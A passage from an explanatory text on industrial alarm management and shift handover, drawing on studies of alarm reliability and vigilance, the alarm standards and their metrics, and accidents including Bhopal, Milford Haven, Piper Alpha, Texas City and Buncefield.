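In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues measured how often people respond to alarms that are sometimes false. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students adjusted how often they responded to match the alarms' reliability. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

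Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if a person has no information beyond the alarm. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Matching is also right 62.5% of the time when only 25% of alarms are true, and the person also misses three-quarters of the real emergencies. If a missed emergency does far more harm than an interruption, the best policy is to respond every time, even at that 25% rate.

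Field evidence is less clear-cut. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for the effect among American air traffic controllers. They analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were on course to pass too close, 45% of them false. Control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody responded to, but the researchers found no sign that controllers were ignoring the true ones or responding to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

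The difference probably arises because controllers can watch the aircraft on radar and judge a conflict for themselves. A false alert therefore does them little harm, and they often know about a real conflict before the alert sounds. The students had a separate task that competed for their attention, and ignoring alarms let them get on with it. If so, false alarms do the most damage where the alarm is the operator's main evidence and checking it takes time away from something else, and the least where the operator has an independent view of the danger and uses it.

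### Bhopal: a normal reading and an abnormal rise

An operator can also fail to recognise a fault because a single reading does not show a trend. The usual example is the release of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, on the night of 2–3 December 1984. Water had entered storage Tank 610 and set off a reaction that heated the contents until a safety valve opened. HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984* puts the immediate deaths at about 2,000 and the injured in the tens of thousands, but says the exact numbers are uncertain.

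Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarises the company's own investigation. Its figures are absolute pressures, converted here to psig:

| Time | Event or pressure in Tank 610 |
|---|---|
| 10.20 p.m. | 2 psig |
| 10.45 p.m. | Shift change |
| 11.00 p.m. | 10 psig |
| 12.15 a.m. | About 31 psig, then rapidly to 55 psig, the top of the scale |

The often-quoted figures of 2 and 10 psig therefore accurately report what the company found. The archived encyclopaedia article *Bhopal disaster* calls this a fivefold increase, which is true only of gauge pressure. Absolute pressure rose by about half. The rise of 8 psi in forty minutes matters more than either ratio. The permitted range was 2 to 25 psig, so the Bulletin considers that the new operator was justified in taking 10 as normal. It adds that nobody seems to have considered sudden rises, as opposed to the pressure at a given moment.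 At the same rate of rise, the pressure would have left the permitted range at about 12.15 a.m. It was well past the limit by then because the reaction was accelerating, but even a straight-line projection from the two readings would have given over an hour's warning.

A change in working methods had made 10 psig look ordinary. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) reports that the designers intended the tank to stay at no more than 2 psig, with pumps moving the MIC to the next unit. Staff later stopped using the pumps, presumably because they were unreliable, and pushed the liquid out with nitrogen instead, which required at least 14 psig. A reading of 10, which would have stood out under the original design, could now mean that somebody was preparing a transfer. The crew had also tried and failed to pressurise this tank on the two previous days, so they might have welcomed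 a rise.

Nitrogen and a chemical reaction both raise the pressure, so the pressure trend alone might not have shown operators which was the cause. The temperature would have, because a runaway reaction heats the liquid. But the plant had shut down the tank's refrigeration in June, which let the MIC warm from around 0°C to 15–20°C, and had disconnected the temperature alarm without resetting it for the warmer liquid. Nobody recorded the temperature that evening. Union Carbide conceded at a news conference, covered in the Los Angeles Times article *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, that an alarm system was among the equipment not working that night. The operators at Bhopal therefore failed to recognise what a reading meant, and had no working alarm to draw their attention to it.

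Retellings overstate how certain it is that the trend was lost at the shift change. The Bulletin says it is unknown whether the new operator had seen the earlier figure, and treats poor communication between the shifts only as a possibility. Other accounts imply a different failure. In *Bhopal disaster*, two senior employees assumed that the instrument was wrong, and the popular history *Explosion kills 2000 at pesticide plant* also has workers blaming the gauges. Staff who suspected the gauge must have noticed the change in the reading and distrusted it. HSE also describes the operator noticing that the pressure was higher than normal, though still within the tank's working pressure.

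The evidence behind all these versions is poor. The pressure readings come from a company with a strong interest in the outcome. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) sets out four competing theories of how the water entered, including sabotage, which a consultancy proposed in a report for Union Carbide. The report based its case partly on a claim that someone had altered log sheets. Everyone on shift disputes the sabotage theory, but if anyone did alter the logs, the evening's readings are less reliable too. Bhopal is still good evidence that a reading within limits can hide a dangerous rise, though the evidence that a bad handover hid this one is weak.

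### Fixation

Fixation means keeping to a first explanation while evidence against it accumulates. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods describe three patterns in *Fixation errors* (1990). People may hold to one explanation and reinterpret everything to fit it. They may consider one possibility after another but never the right one. Or they may keep believing that nothing is seriously wrong. The staff on Line 6B mainly showed the first pattern, attributing the alarms to column separation.

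Ambiguous early evidence can delay recognition. For *Interference in visual recognition* (1964), Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people pictures of everyday objects that came slowly into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture saw more of the sequence but took longer to recognise the object than those who started with a clearer one. Bruner and Potter attribute this partly to people finding it hard to abandon wrong guesses they had made from the blurred picture. The crew on duty has to interpret the first readings of a developing fault, which are often the most ambiguous, whereas a newcomer can start from the clearer evidence that comes later.

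The experiment used photographs and its viewers had nothing at stake, so it supports the mechanism but not any particular error rate in a control room. It is also reasonable for operators not to change their minds at every new reading. In the leak example, an operator who begins at odds of 1 to 20 should keep the harmless explanation through all ten uninformative alarms. The error begins when the operator sees a reading that the explanation cannot account for and invents a new reason to dismiss it.

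A related tendency, which Moray and Rotenberg call cognitive lockup, affects attention more than belief. The people in their experiments preferred to deal with faults one at a time and would not act on another until they had finished with the first. Their eye movements showed that they looked at a fault many times before intervening. Of the three reasons for inaction given above, being busy with another fault fitted the data best. Stanton points out that this habit has advantages, because an operator who breaks off a repair halfway may forget an important part of it. But it also means that an operator can leave an alarm unanswered after seeing it repeatedly, even if they neither misunderstand nor distrust it.

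### Declining vigilance

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period. The classic study is Norman Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), prompted by concern that wartime radar operators were missing submarines. Servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step a second. The pointer made a double step twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate then rose only slightly, to about 28% in the last half-hour.

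Most of the loss came within the first hour, long before the end of an eight- or twelve-hour shift. Signal detection theory suggests two possible causes. The watcher may become less able to tell a double step from a single one (a fall in d′) or less willing to report a double step (a stricter criterion). Later studies found both, depending on the task. The difference matters in practice because rest may restore sensitivity but will not by itself change a watcher's belief that signals are rare.

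Mackworth's dial had no horn, whereas a control room alarm is designed to attract attention, so declining vigilance mainly affects the detection of faults that have not triggered an alarm. Stanton cites Lisanne Bainbridge's three ways in which operators discover a problem: they respond to an alarm, they think of something that needs checking, or they happen to notice it while doing something else. A tired or bored operator still hears an alarm but is less likely to check a reading unprompted, which was the only way to find the rise at Bhopal. Control rooms also have long quiet periods. Dadashi and colleagues recorded little more than one alarm an hour, which the operators considered fairly typical, particularly at night, and the researchers identify vigilance as a likely problem.

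Giving operators less to do may not help them detect faults. Wickens and Kessel, whose experiments Stanton also describes, compared people who controlled a system by hand with people who only monitored an automatic one. The monitors could concentrate on detecting faults, but they lost the up-to-date picture of the system's behaviour that the manual controllers kept while doing two tasks at once. Which group did better depended largely on the workload.

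### Predicting a wrong response

If operators behave differently when they recognise what an alarm means, a control system might be able to identify an operator who is going wrong. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Managing the unexpected*, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. Ninety-two people took part, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with some staff, and the analysis covers 87. Each handled three faults of increasing difficulty, the hardest of which produced a flood of alarms. The simulator logged the alarms raised and acknowledged, the displays opened and the time taken to act.

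The best statistical model correctly classified 89.5% of the outcomes as error or no error, but a model that always predicted success would have scored 72%, because 72% of the test cases contained no error. The model caught 78% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 6% of the successes. As with any alarm, a smaller share of its warnings are right when faults are rare. Errors were common in the experiment, and 84% of the model's warnings were right. If operators made an error in only one response out of 100, about 12% of its warnings would be right at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

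The number of alarms was the strongest single predictor, followed by the difficulty of the scenario. Neither reveals much about the operator's thinking. Wrong actions can set off more alarms, so a high count may be a result of the error. The counts also cover whole trials, so the model classified attempts only after they had finished, too late for a warning to help.

The study's negative results are more informative. Reaction time, measured from the start of the fault to the operator's first switch to manual control, had no predictive value, so a prompt response was not a sign that the operator had understood the fault. Acknowledgements were ambiguous too. In the hardest scenario, participants whose alarms were ranked by importance acknowledged more of them than participants with unranked alarms, and made fewer errors. But those who also had an AI adviser acknowledged more than a comparable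 group without one, and did not make significantly fewer errors. The participants averaged 25 years of age and few had worked in a control room, so experienced operators may behave differently. Even so, a company that judges its operators by how quickly they acknowledge alarms and respond has little reason to think it is measuring recognition.

### The hindsight objection

One objection to all of this evidence is that a warning looks clear only to someone who knows what happened next. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to rate the probability of several outcomes. Those who were first told that one outcome had occurred rated it as more probable than people who were told nothing did. They also judged the relevance of facts in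 the account differently. The bias remained when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, so an investigator can't remove it just by trying to be fair.

One account of Bhopal may describe a pressure reading with hindsight. *Explosion kills 2000 at pesticide plant* says that at 11 p.m. the gauges began to indicate "a dangerous level of pressure", but the Bulletin and HSE both put the same reading within the tank's limits. The danger came from a reaction that the reading did not show, and it became clear only from the outcome.

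The objection is strong against any argument that merely lists the missed signals in order. To answer it, investigators have to reconstruct the choice as it stood at the time. They must show that the information had reached the person concerned, or was on a screen that person had reason to open, rather than only stored in a log. They must then count how often the same signal appeared when nothing was wrong. A signal that preceded the accident but also appeared on 200 uneventful nights was a weak warning, however obvious it now seems, and investigators who study only the accident never see those nights. Finally, they must identify evidence that the harmless explanation could not account for, and show that the staff could reasonably have obtained it in time.

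A rule written before the accident is especially good evidence, because nobody who wrote it knew the outcome. The NTSB's case about Line 6B is persuasive largely because Enbridge's procedures already required a shutdown. Where no such rule exists, investigators can mix the accident records with records from harmless nights and test whether experienced operators who do not know what happened can pick out the real emergency.

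The criticism of the Bhopal operator does not pass these tests. A pressure of 10 psig was within the permitted range, it is unclear whether the operator knew the earlier reading, and the published accounts do not record how often the pressure rose as quickly during a routine transfer. The criticism of the plant's management is much better founded, because managers knew, or could easily have known, that the refrigeration was off and the temperature alarm disconnected, and they had nearly six months to act.

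## Too many alarms, and alarms left switched off for the next shift

Operators can also miss an alarm because hundreds of others arrive with it. On 24 July 1994, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and exploded. exida's *When Good Alarms Go Bad* (2015) reports 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

That morning, lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit. The operators had to call the fire brigade and shut that unit down while keeping the neighbouring catalytic cracker running. The upset interrupted the flow through two of the cracker's vessels, and their outlet valves closed to stop them emptying. The operators restored the flow, but the second vessel's outlet valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled with liquid, which escaped through a relief valve into the knock-out drum,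 a tank that catches liquid before gas reaches the flare. The drum overfilled and a pipe leading from it broke.

The drum had a high-level alarm, but the operators did not respond to it. exida attributes this to the flood of other alarms. Two operators sharing 275 alarms equally would have had 4.8 seconds for each.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the accident not only to the alarms but also to poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, displays without an overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve indication. But the drum's level did not depend on that indication, so the high-level alarm could have alerted the operators even while they misunderstood the valve.

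HSE's investigators recommended limiting alarms to a number that an operator can monitor and making safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. They also said a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. One reason, according to HSE's *Control systems*, is that designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim a failure rate as low as one in 100, but no lower.

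HSE then commissioned a survey of alarm systems and in 2000 published an information sheet, *Better Alarm Handling*. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* summarises the sheet's three steps as finding out whether the site has a problem, deciding what to do about it, and checking the results.

### The standards and the alarm life cycle

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and the international standard, IEC 62682, adapted it in 2014. ISA used the international version as the starting point for its 2016 revision, which is still current. IEC based its second edition, published in December 2022, on that revision and describes the technical changes as minor, so the two standards largely agree. The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), covers the same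 life cycle. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that this edition also adds material on remote sites.

The life cycle has ten stages. A company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm on its site and who is responsible for it. Staff then identify possible alarms and rationalise them, which means deciding whether each one is justified and recording how it should work. Engineers design the alarms in detail and put them into service. During operation, operators respond to the alarms, while maintenance staff test and repair them. The company also monitors the system's performance, controls changes to it (management of change) and periodically audits the whole process. If monitoring reveals a bad alarm, staff rationalise it again.

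### Taking one alarm through rationalisation

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A rationalisation team typically includes a process engineer, a controls engineer, an experienced operator and, where necessary, a safety engineer.

The high-level alarm on the 10-metre tank in the earlier example shows how the team works. That tank was filling at 0.3 metres an hour, but the team must plan for the fastest credible rise, which in this example is 1.2 metres an hour. It allows 10 minutes for the operator to notice and understand the alarm, 15 minutes to get the shift lead's consent, 30 minutes for a technician to close the valve, and a margin of 20 minutes. That makes 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours:

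setpoint = overflow level − rate of rise × time needed = 10 − 1.2 × 1.25 = 8.5 metres

| Item | The team's record |
|---|---|
| Cause | The inlet valve has not closed, or someone has left a transfer running |
| Consequence | The tank overflows and spills flammable liquid |
| Required action | Get the shift lead's consent, send a technician to close the valve, and check that the level stops rising |
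| Time available | 45 minutes to give the order |
| Priority | Medium |
| Setpoint | 8.5 metres; the alarm clears at 8.4 metres |

An alarm's priority usually depends on how serious the consequence is and how soon it would happen. At this invented site, a spill that leaves more than 30 minutes to act has medium priority, and one that leaves less than 10 has high priority. The gap between 8.5 and 8.4 metres is a deadband, which stops ripples on the liquid's surface from repeatedly switching the alarm on and off.

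Suppose that ordinary deliveries fill the tank to 8.6 metres. The alarm would then sound during normal work, and operators would learn to distrust it. Raising the setpoint would leave less time to respond, so the team would need a quicker response. If the company let the operator order the valve shut without consulting the shift lead, the 15 minutes saved would allow a setpoint of 8.8 metres, and ordinary deliveries would no longer set off the alarm.

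The tank's second alarm, at 9.7 metres, also leaves too little time to respond. It gave an hour's warning of an overflow when the tank was filling more slowly, but at 1.2 metres an hour it gives 15 minutes, half the time the technician needs. The team should set it lower or replace it with an automatic shut-off. The Energy Institute's checklist of alarm problems includes alarms that prompt an operator to do something that should have been automatic.

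### The performance measures

IEC requires companies to monitor their alarm systems, but it gives its numerical limits as recommendations. The main limits in the American and international standards are similar, and they apply to each operator's console:

| Measure | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
| Average rate | About 6 alarms an hour; about 12 is the most an operator can manage |
| Busiest ten minutes | No more than 10 alarms |
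| Time in flood | Less than 1% |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% |
| Chattering alarms | None |
| Standing alarms | Fewer than 5 on any day |
| Spread of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |
| Suppression outside the approved methods | None |

A flood begins when ten or more alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the count falls below five. A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly, commonly three or more times in a minute. An alarm counts here as standing, or "stale" in the standards, once it has been active for more than 24 hours. The limit on high-priority alarms exists because priorities help an operator choose what to do first only if most alarms have a lower priority.

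The following invented log covers four hours at one console. A compressor trips at 17:50, and the night operator takes over at 18:00.

| Period | Alarms | On duty |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00–17:50 | 11, never more than 2 in ten minutes | Day operator |
| 17:50–18:00 | 22 | Day operator |
| 18:00–18:10 | 14 | Night operator |
| 18:10–18:20 | 7 | Night operator |
| 18:20–18:30 | 3 | Night operator |
| 18:30–20:00 | 9, never more than 2 in ten minutes | Night operator |

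There are 66 alarms, an average of 16.5 an hour. The flood lasts from 17:50 to 18:20, which is 12.5% of the four hours. A report compiled by shift would show ten minutes of flood for the day operator and twenty for the night operator, so neither shift's figures would include the whole flood. If 12 of the alarms were high priority, 18 medium and 36 low, the shares would be 18%, 27% and 55%, and the high-priority share would be more than three times the recommended one.

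Suppose one chattering flow alarm produced 18 of the 66 alarms, 12 before the shift change and 6 in the ten minutes after it. Engineers could give it a deadband or a short delay so that it sounded only once. The total would fall to 49, and the busiest ten minutes would contain 11 alarms instead of 22. The flood would still last half an hour because the next two ten-minute counts would be 8 and 7.

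To end the flood, engineers also have to deal with alarms that sound only because the compressor stopped, such as low flow and low pressure downstream. If control logic hid 8 of these in the first ten minutes and 5 in the second, the counts would be 3, 3 and 7, and there would be no flood. In a study that exida quotes, Reising and Montgomery compared real alarm systems with the EEMUA guide and concluded that floods require more sophisticated methods of this kind.

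### Alarms that outlast a shift

The night operator also takes over any alarms the day operator has silenced, disabled or learned to ignore. These fall into four main cases, and IEC sets separate rules and displays for each of the three kinds of suppression.

A standing alarm is visible but no longer prompts anyone to act. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) gives three causes: the corrective action does not work, the equipment is broken or out of use, or the alarm limit suits only one operating state. exida warns that operators come to accept such an alarm as normal. The alarm also can't sound again while it is active, so if the tank's high-level alarm came on at 8.5 metres, it will look the same at 9.6. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) uses standing alarms and critical alarms per operator hour as lead metrics, which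 are meant to reveal a weakness before an accident happens.

Operators shelve an alarm to silence it for a limited time, often because it is chattering. If the day operator shelves an alarm for eight hours at 17:30 and the shift changes at 18:00, the alarm stays silent for seven and a half hours of the night operator's shift, though the night operator had no part in the decision. Setting timers to run out at the shift change could start an alarm flood in the middle of the handover if many shelved alarms returned together. It is better for the two operators to review the list of shelved alarms before 18:00 and for the incoming operator to renew or cancel each entry. IEC includes its clause on shift-change procedures and alarm review in its rules on shelving.

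When an alarm is suppressed by design, control logic hides it because plant conditions indicate that it is irrelevant. For example, the logic may hide a low-flow alarm when someone has stopped the pump on purpose. Because no operator chose to hide the alarm, neither shift may think to mention it. The logic could also hide an alarm that the crew needed if it relied on a valve indication as wrong as the one at Milford Haven.

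Maintenance staff take an alarm out of service while they repair or test equipment. exida describes this as an administrative process that uses a permit system. The alarm may stay disabled for days, and the person who signed the permit may have gone home before the work finishes. The job is complete only when someone has tested the alarm and put it back into service.

| State | How the next shift may misread it | What should pass with it |
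|---|---|---|
| Standing | "It's always on, so it doesn't matter" | The present reading, its trend, the cause, and the level at which someone must act |
| Shelved | "It's quiet, so the problem has gone" | Who shelved it and why, when it returns, and the incoming operator's agreement |
| Suppressed by design | "There's no alarm, so the equipment is healthy" | The condition that hides it, and a check that the condition is true |
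| Out of service | "The alarm would have sounded by now" | The permit, its expiry time, who may extend it, and what replaces the alarm meanwhile |

Silence from a working alarm is good evidence that the plant is normal. Suppose a fault has a 1% probability and an alarm sounds for 93.3% of faults and 6.7% of normal readings, as in the middle row of the earlier setpoint table. If the alarm is working and silent, the probability of a fault drops to about 0.07%. A suppressed alarm is silent either way, so the probability stays at 1%. An incoming operator who doesn't know the alarm is suppressed will underestimate the risk about fourteenfold.

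Authorisation for shelving or disabling an alarm should therefore be stricter when the plant depends more on that alarm. An operator might be allowed to shelve a low-priority alarm alone, while disabling the tank's high-level alarm would require the shift lead's signature and a substitute check. IEC has separate provisions for "highly managed alarms", the class that needs the most control.

The substitute check must also be frequent enough. If the tank's alarm is out of service, someone can read the level by hand and act at 8.5 metres. With readings every 30 minutes, if the level passes 8.5 metres just after a reading, the operator learns of it only 45 minutes before the overflow, which is exactly how long consent and the technician's work take. Readings every ten minutes would restore the original 20-minute margin.

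A changed setpoint can do as much harm as suppression, and it does not appear on a list of suppressed alarms. Siemens says settings change from one operator to the next because of a lack of management-of-change procedures. If a night operator tired of nuisance alarms raises the tank's alarm setpoint from 8.5 to 9.2 metres, the alarm will still work when tested. But if the level is rising at its fastest rate, the alarm will sound only 40 minutes before the tank overflows, and the next operator needs 55 minutes to respond.

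The US Chemical Safety Board found that both the day and night drillers at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma had chosen to turn off the entire alarm system before a blowout and fire killed five workers there in January 2018. The designers had not adapted the system to the rig's different operating states, so it could sound when nothing was wrong. Because it was off, neither driller received an alarm as the volume of returning drilling fluid rose, which is a sign that gas is entering the well. A handover note about the system would have achieved little, since both drillers already worked with it off. The system needed alarms that suited each stage of the work, and somebody outside the two shifts needed to know that it was off.

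An alarm can also fail to sound when nobody has suppressed it. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a tank's level gauge failed, so its high-level alarm did not sound. An independent switch, which should have raised another alarm and stopped the flow, failed too. A list of suppressed alarms would not have shown an incoming operator either failure. Comparing the fuel delivered with the change in level could have exposed the gauge fault, because the reading should not stay constant while a tank is receiving fuel.

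### The evidence for the limits

The limits on alarm rates come largely from industry experience and expert judgement. In HSE's survey, published in 1998, Bransby and Jenkinson visited 15 plants and questioned 96 operators. A survey like this can show what operators face and what they find tolerable, but not the alarm rate at which accidents become more likely, because major accidents are too rare and the plants differ in too many other ways.

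Arithmetic partly supports the average rate. If an alarm takes three minutes to deal with, one every ten minutes occupies 30% of an operator's time and two occupy 60%. At ten alarms every ten minutes, half an hour's work arrives in each ten-minute period and the backlog grows quickly. But if each alarm takes only 30 seconds, ten of them take five minutes. The rate an operator can manage therefore depends on how much work each alarm requires, which is why the standards present their figures as approximate.

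Simulator studies suggest that people can keep up with more alarms than the recommended average, at least for a short time. In *Performance of Control Room Operators in Alarm Management*, a 2011 Louisiana State University thesis, Dileep Buddaraju tested students on a simulated pipeline at several alarm rates. Their responses became clearly worse only at 20 alarms in ten minutes, twice the flood threshold. The students had simple tasks and short sessions, whereas a real operator also has to handle telephone calls, permits and perhaps a fire. The result gives reason to doubt that performance collapses at exactly ten alarms in ten minutes, but it doesn't justify running a plant near that rate for twelve hours.

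Amazu's study of a simulated formaldehyde plant adds little support for any particular limit on the alarm rate, because the operators' errors could have raised the number of alarms. A low alarm rate also does not guarantee that operators will recognize a real fault. The railway electricity controllers Dadashi observed had few alarms, yet they knew of real faults that colleagues had explained away.

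The limits are most useful for finding obviously overloaded systems. A console that averages 40 alarms an hour needs attention whether the correct maximum is 6, 12 or 20, but the evidence does not support treating 5 an hour as safe and 7 as dangerous.

### Good averages and a bad upset

A plant can meet its targets for average alarm rate and time in flood and still overwhelm its operators in an emergency. In a 30-day month, the 1% limit on flood time allows 7.2 hours. The 11 minutes at Milford Haven would be 0.025% of the month, and the 275 alarms would raise the monthly average by less than 0.4 an hour, so a console that otherwise averaged 5 alarms an hour would still be below the recommended 6.

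The limit of ten alarms in the busiest ten minutes would catch such a flood, so any company that reports only monthly averages is leaving out the measure it most needs. However, the limit is so hard to meet in a serious upset that managers may get used to missing it. Also, 12 alarms and 250 both count simply as exceeding the limit.

Companies can learn more by examining alarm floods one at a time. Staff can replay the log, find the alarm that mattered most and count the others that arrived around it. They can then run the same upset on a simulator and test whether an operator who does not know the cause finds that alarm in time. Start-ups and shutdowns merit the same review because the Energy Institute's checklist identifies them as periods when overload may be a particular problem. EEMUA's current guide separates workload in abnormal operations from workload in steady running, and classifies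 alarm systems by state, from robust to overloaded.

The measures can also improve for bad reasons. Staff can lower the average rate by shelving, suppressing or deleting alarms, and exida lists removing needed alarms among the ways rationalisation fails. The system at Pryor Trust would have scored perfectly on both average rate and time in flood while it was switched off. Companies should therefore publish the number of suppressed alarms, and how long each has been suppressed, next to the alarm rate. If the rate halves in the same month that the shelved list doubles, operators may be getting fewer alarms about the same problems.

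## What a shift handover must carry, and how it fails

An incoming operator needs more than a list of suppressed alarms. The outgoing operator should pass on facts, such as the level in a tank or which equipment is under repair. They should also explain where the operation is heading, including what they expect to happen next and what would show that expectation to be wrong. Finally, they should hand over responsibility at a moment that both operators know.

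Official guidance has tended to concentrate on the facts. *Pass it on! Revisiting shift handover after Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) quotes an HSE definition in which the goal of handover is "accurate, reliable communication of task-relevant information". It also cites the aviation researcher Alan Hobbs, who concluded from studies in several industries that a handover works best when it covers problems, possible solutions and intentions as well as finished work.

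Suppose the day operator finds the open inlet valve on the filling tank, gets the shift lead's consent and sends a technician at 17:45, fifteen minutes before the shift ends.

| | Thin log entry | Useful log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "High level on tank. Tech informed." | The inlet valve did not close. Level 8.7 m at 18:00, rising 0.3 m an hour. Technician sent at 17:45 |
| Direction | Nothing | The valve should be shut by 18:15, with the level just below 8.8 m. If the level reaches 8.9 m (at 18:40), the job has failed. Last time to send someone again: 21:50 |
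| Responsibility | Nothing | The night operator took over at 18:05 and will check the level at 18:20 |

The thin entry is true, but a night operator could easily read it and think the problem was solved. The useful entry contains a prediction that the night operator can test, so if the technician closes the wrong valve, they find out by 18:40 instead of at 21:20, when the second alarm sounds.

### Piper Alpha: a fact that nobody passed on

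Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded on the evening of 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Two pumps, A and B, handled condensate, a liquid made up mainly of propane. The day crew had shut down pump A for maintenance. As a separate job, contractors had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing. They had not refitted it by the evening, so they covered the open pipe with a metal disc called a blind flange.

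Pump B stopped at about 9:45 p.m. and the night crew could not restart it. They knew that maintenance on pump A had hardly begun, so they thought that pump was fit to run. *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, reports that the two shifts had discussed the state of the pump work but not the safety valve, and that nobody had recorded the valve's removal in the control-room or maintenance logs. When the crew tried to start pump A, condensate escaped at a flange and exploded.

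The night crew had received a partial account of pump A, which was arguably more dangerous than none because it gave them an answer to why the pump was off. With no account, they would have had to ask. EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* (2019) adds that the platform had no written handover procedure and let the lead operator decide what went in the log.

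Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed the permit system as well as the handover, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. A permit to work is a form that authorises a job and records the precautions it needs. The valve and the pump maintenance had separate permits with no cross-reference, so an operator who looked up one would not find the other. If the crew had kept its records by equipment, the entry for pump A would have listed both jobs. A lock on the pump's starter would have been safer still, because it would have kept the pump from starting even if everyone forgot the valve.

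The inquiry had to infer much of this. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* notes that little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The inquiry therefore concluded only that the leak at the flange, which may have released as little as 30 kg in thirty seconds, was the most likely cause of the first explosion.

### Texas City: a thin log entry and no overlap

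On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot distillation tower. The official account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

The night crew began filling the tower, whose level instrument covered only about the bottom nine feet. A high-level alarm sounded shortly after 3 a.m. and stayed active. A second, independent alarm should have followed but failed to sound. When the crew stopped filling at about 3:30 a.m., the instrument read 99%.

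The night lead operator, who had filled the tower from a small control room near the unit, left about an hour before his shift ended. He briefly updated the night operator in the central control room. The log entry for the unit read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with" ("raff" is raffinate, the liquid in the tower). The entry did not give the level, list the equipment that was already full or identify the next step in the start-up procedure. Nobody had marked off the completed steps on the procedure.

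The day operator took over at about 6 a.m. from the colleague in the central control room, who knew about the filling only second-hand. The day supervisor arrived more than an hour after the shift change, when the night crew had gone, and received no handover. He left later that morning because of a family emergency, and Brazier (2007) points out in notes on the investigation that nobody provided effective cover.

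At 9:51 a.m., the day crew began adding more liquid and left the tower's outlet closed for about three hours. The level climbed to about 158 feet, far outside the instrument's range, while the instrument showed it slowly falling. Liquid overflowed from the top of the tower into the relief system and out of a vent stack, and the vapour ignited at 1:20 p.m.

A better log entry might not have prevented the Texas City explosion, which EHS Today calls a total failure of shift handover management. The fatal filling took place on the day shift, and a misleading instrument concealed it. Brazier also notes that the flow into the unit and the flow out of it appeared on different screens, which made the discrepancy hard to see. With a good handover, the day crew would have known that the tower already held as much liquid as the instrument could measure, and that the active alarm was therefore a reason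 to remove liquid before adding more. They would then have had reason to question the filling, though they might still have trusted the instrument.

### Buncefield: the wrong tank and the sticking gauge

At the Buncefield oil depot on 11 December 2005, a stuck gauge and a failed switch let a petrol tank overflow without an alarm. The vapour exploded at about 6 a.m. and injured 43 people.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, according to the British authorities' final report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011). Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its top position and letting it settle. They recorded only some of the faults, and the maintenance contractors never found the cause. Fourteen faults in about 200 twelve-hour shifts is roughly one every fifteen shifts, so each supervisor would have seen only a few. The people able to replace the gauge could have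 seen the pattern only in a record shared by all the shifts.

On the night of the accident, the supervisors were also wrong about which pipeline was feeding which tank. Wilkinson, who worked on the investigation, attributes this partly to the preceding handovers. Three pipelines supplied the depot, but the pipeline log had no agreed space for the busiest one. The supervisors had designed the logs largely by themselves. They usually talked for about ten minutes at the change of shift, and nothing required them to check the tank and pipeline displays together. Their mistake about the pipelines could also have made the stuck gauge harder to notice, because a supervisor who thought the petrol was going into another tank would expect a constant level.

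Wilkinson and Lardner describe several circumstances that made these handovers especially vulnerable. The four handovers before the accident all coincided with busy periods on the pipelines. In one of the earlier ones, a supervisor had worked independently for only six weeks. On the Saturday, one supervisor covered two roles and worked with a fairly new technician. That supervisor also handed over to a colleague and later took over again from the same colleague. Someone who passes on a mistaken picture and gets it back twelve hours later may think the colleague has independently confirmed it.

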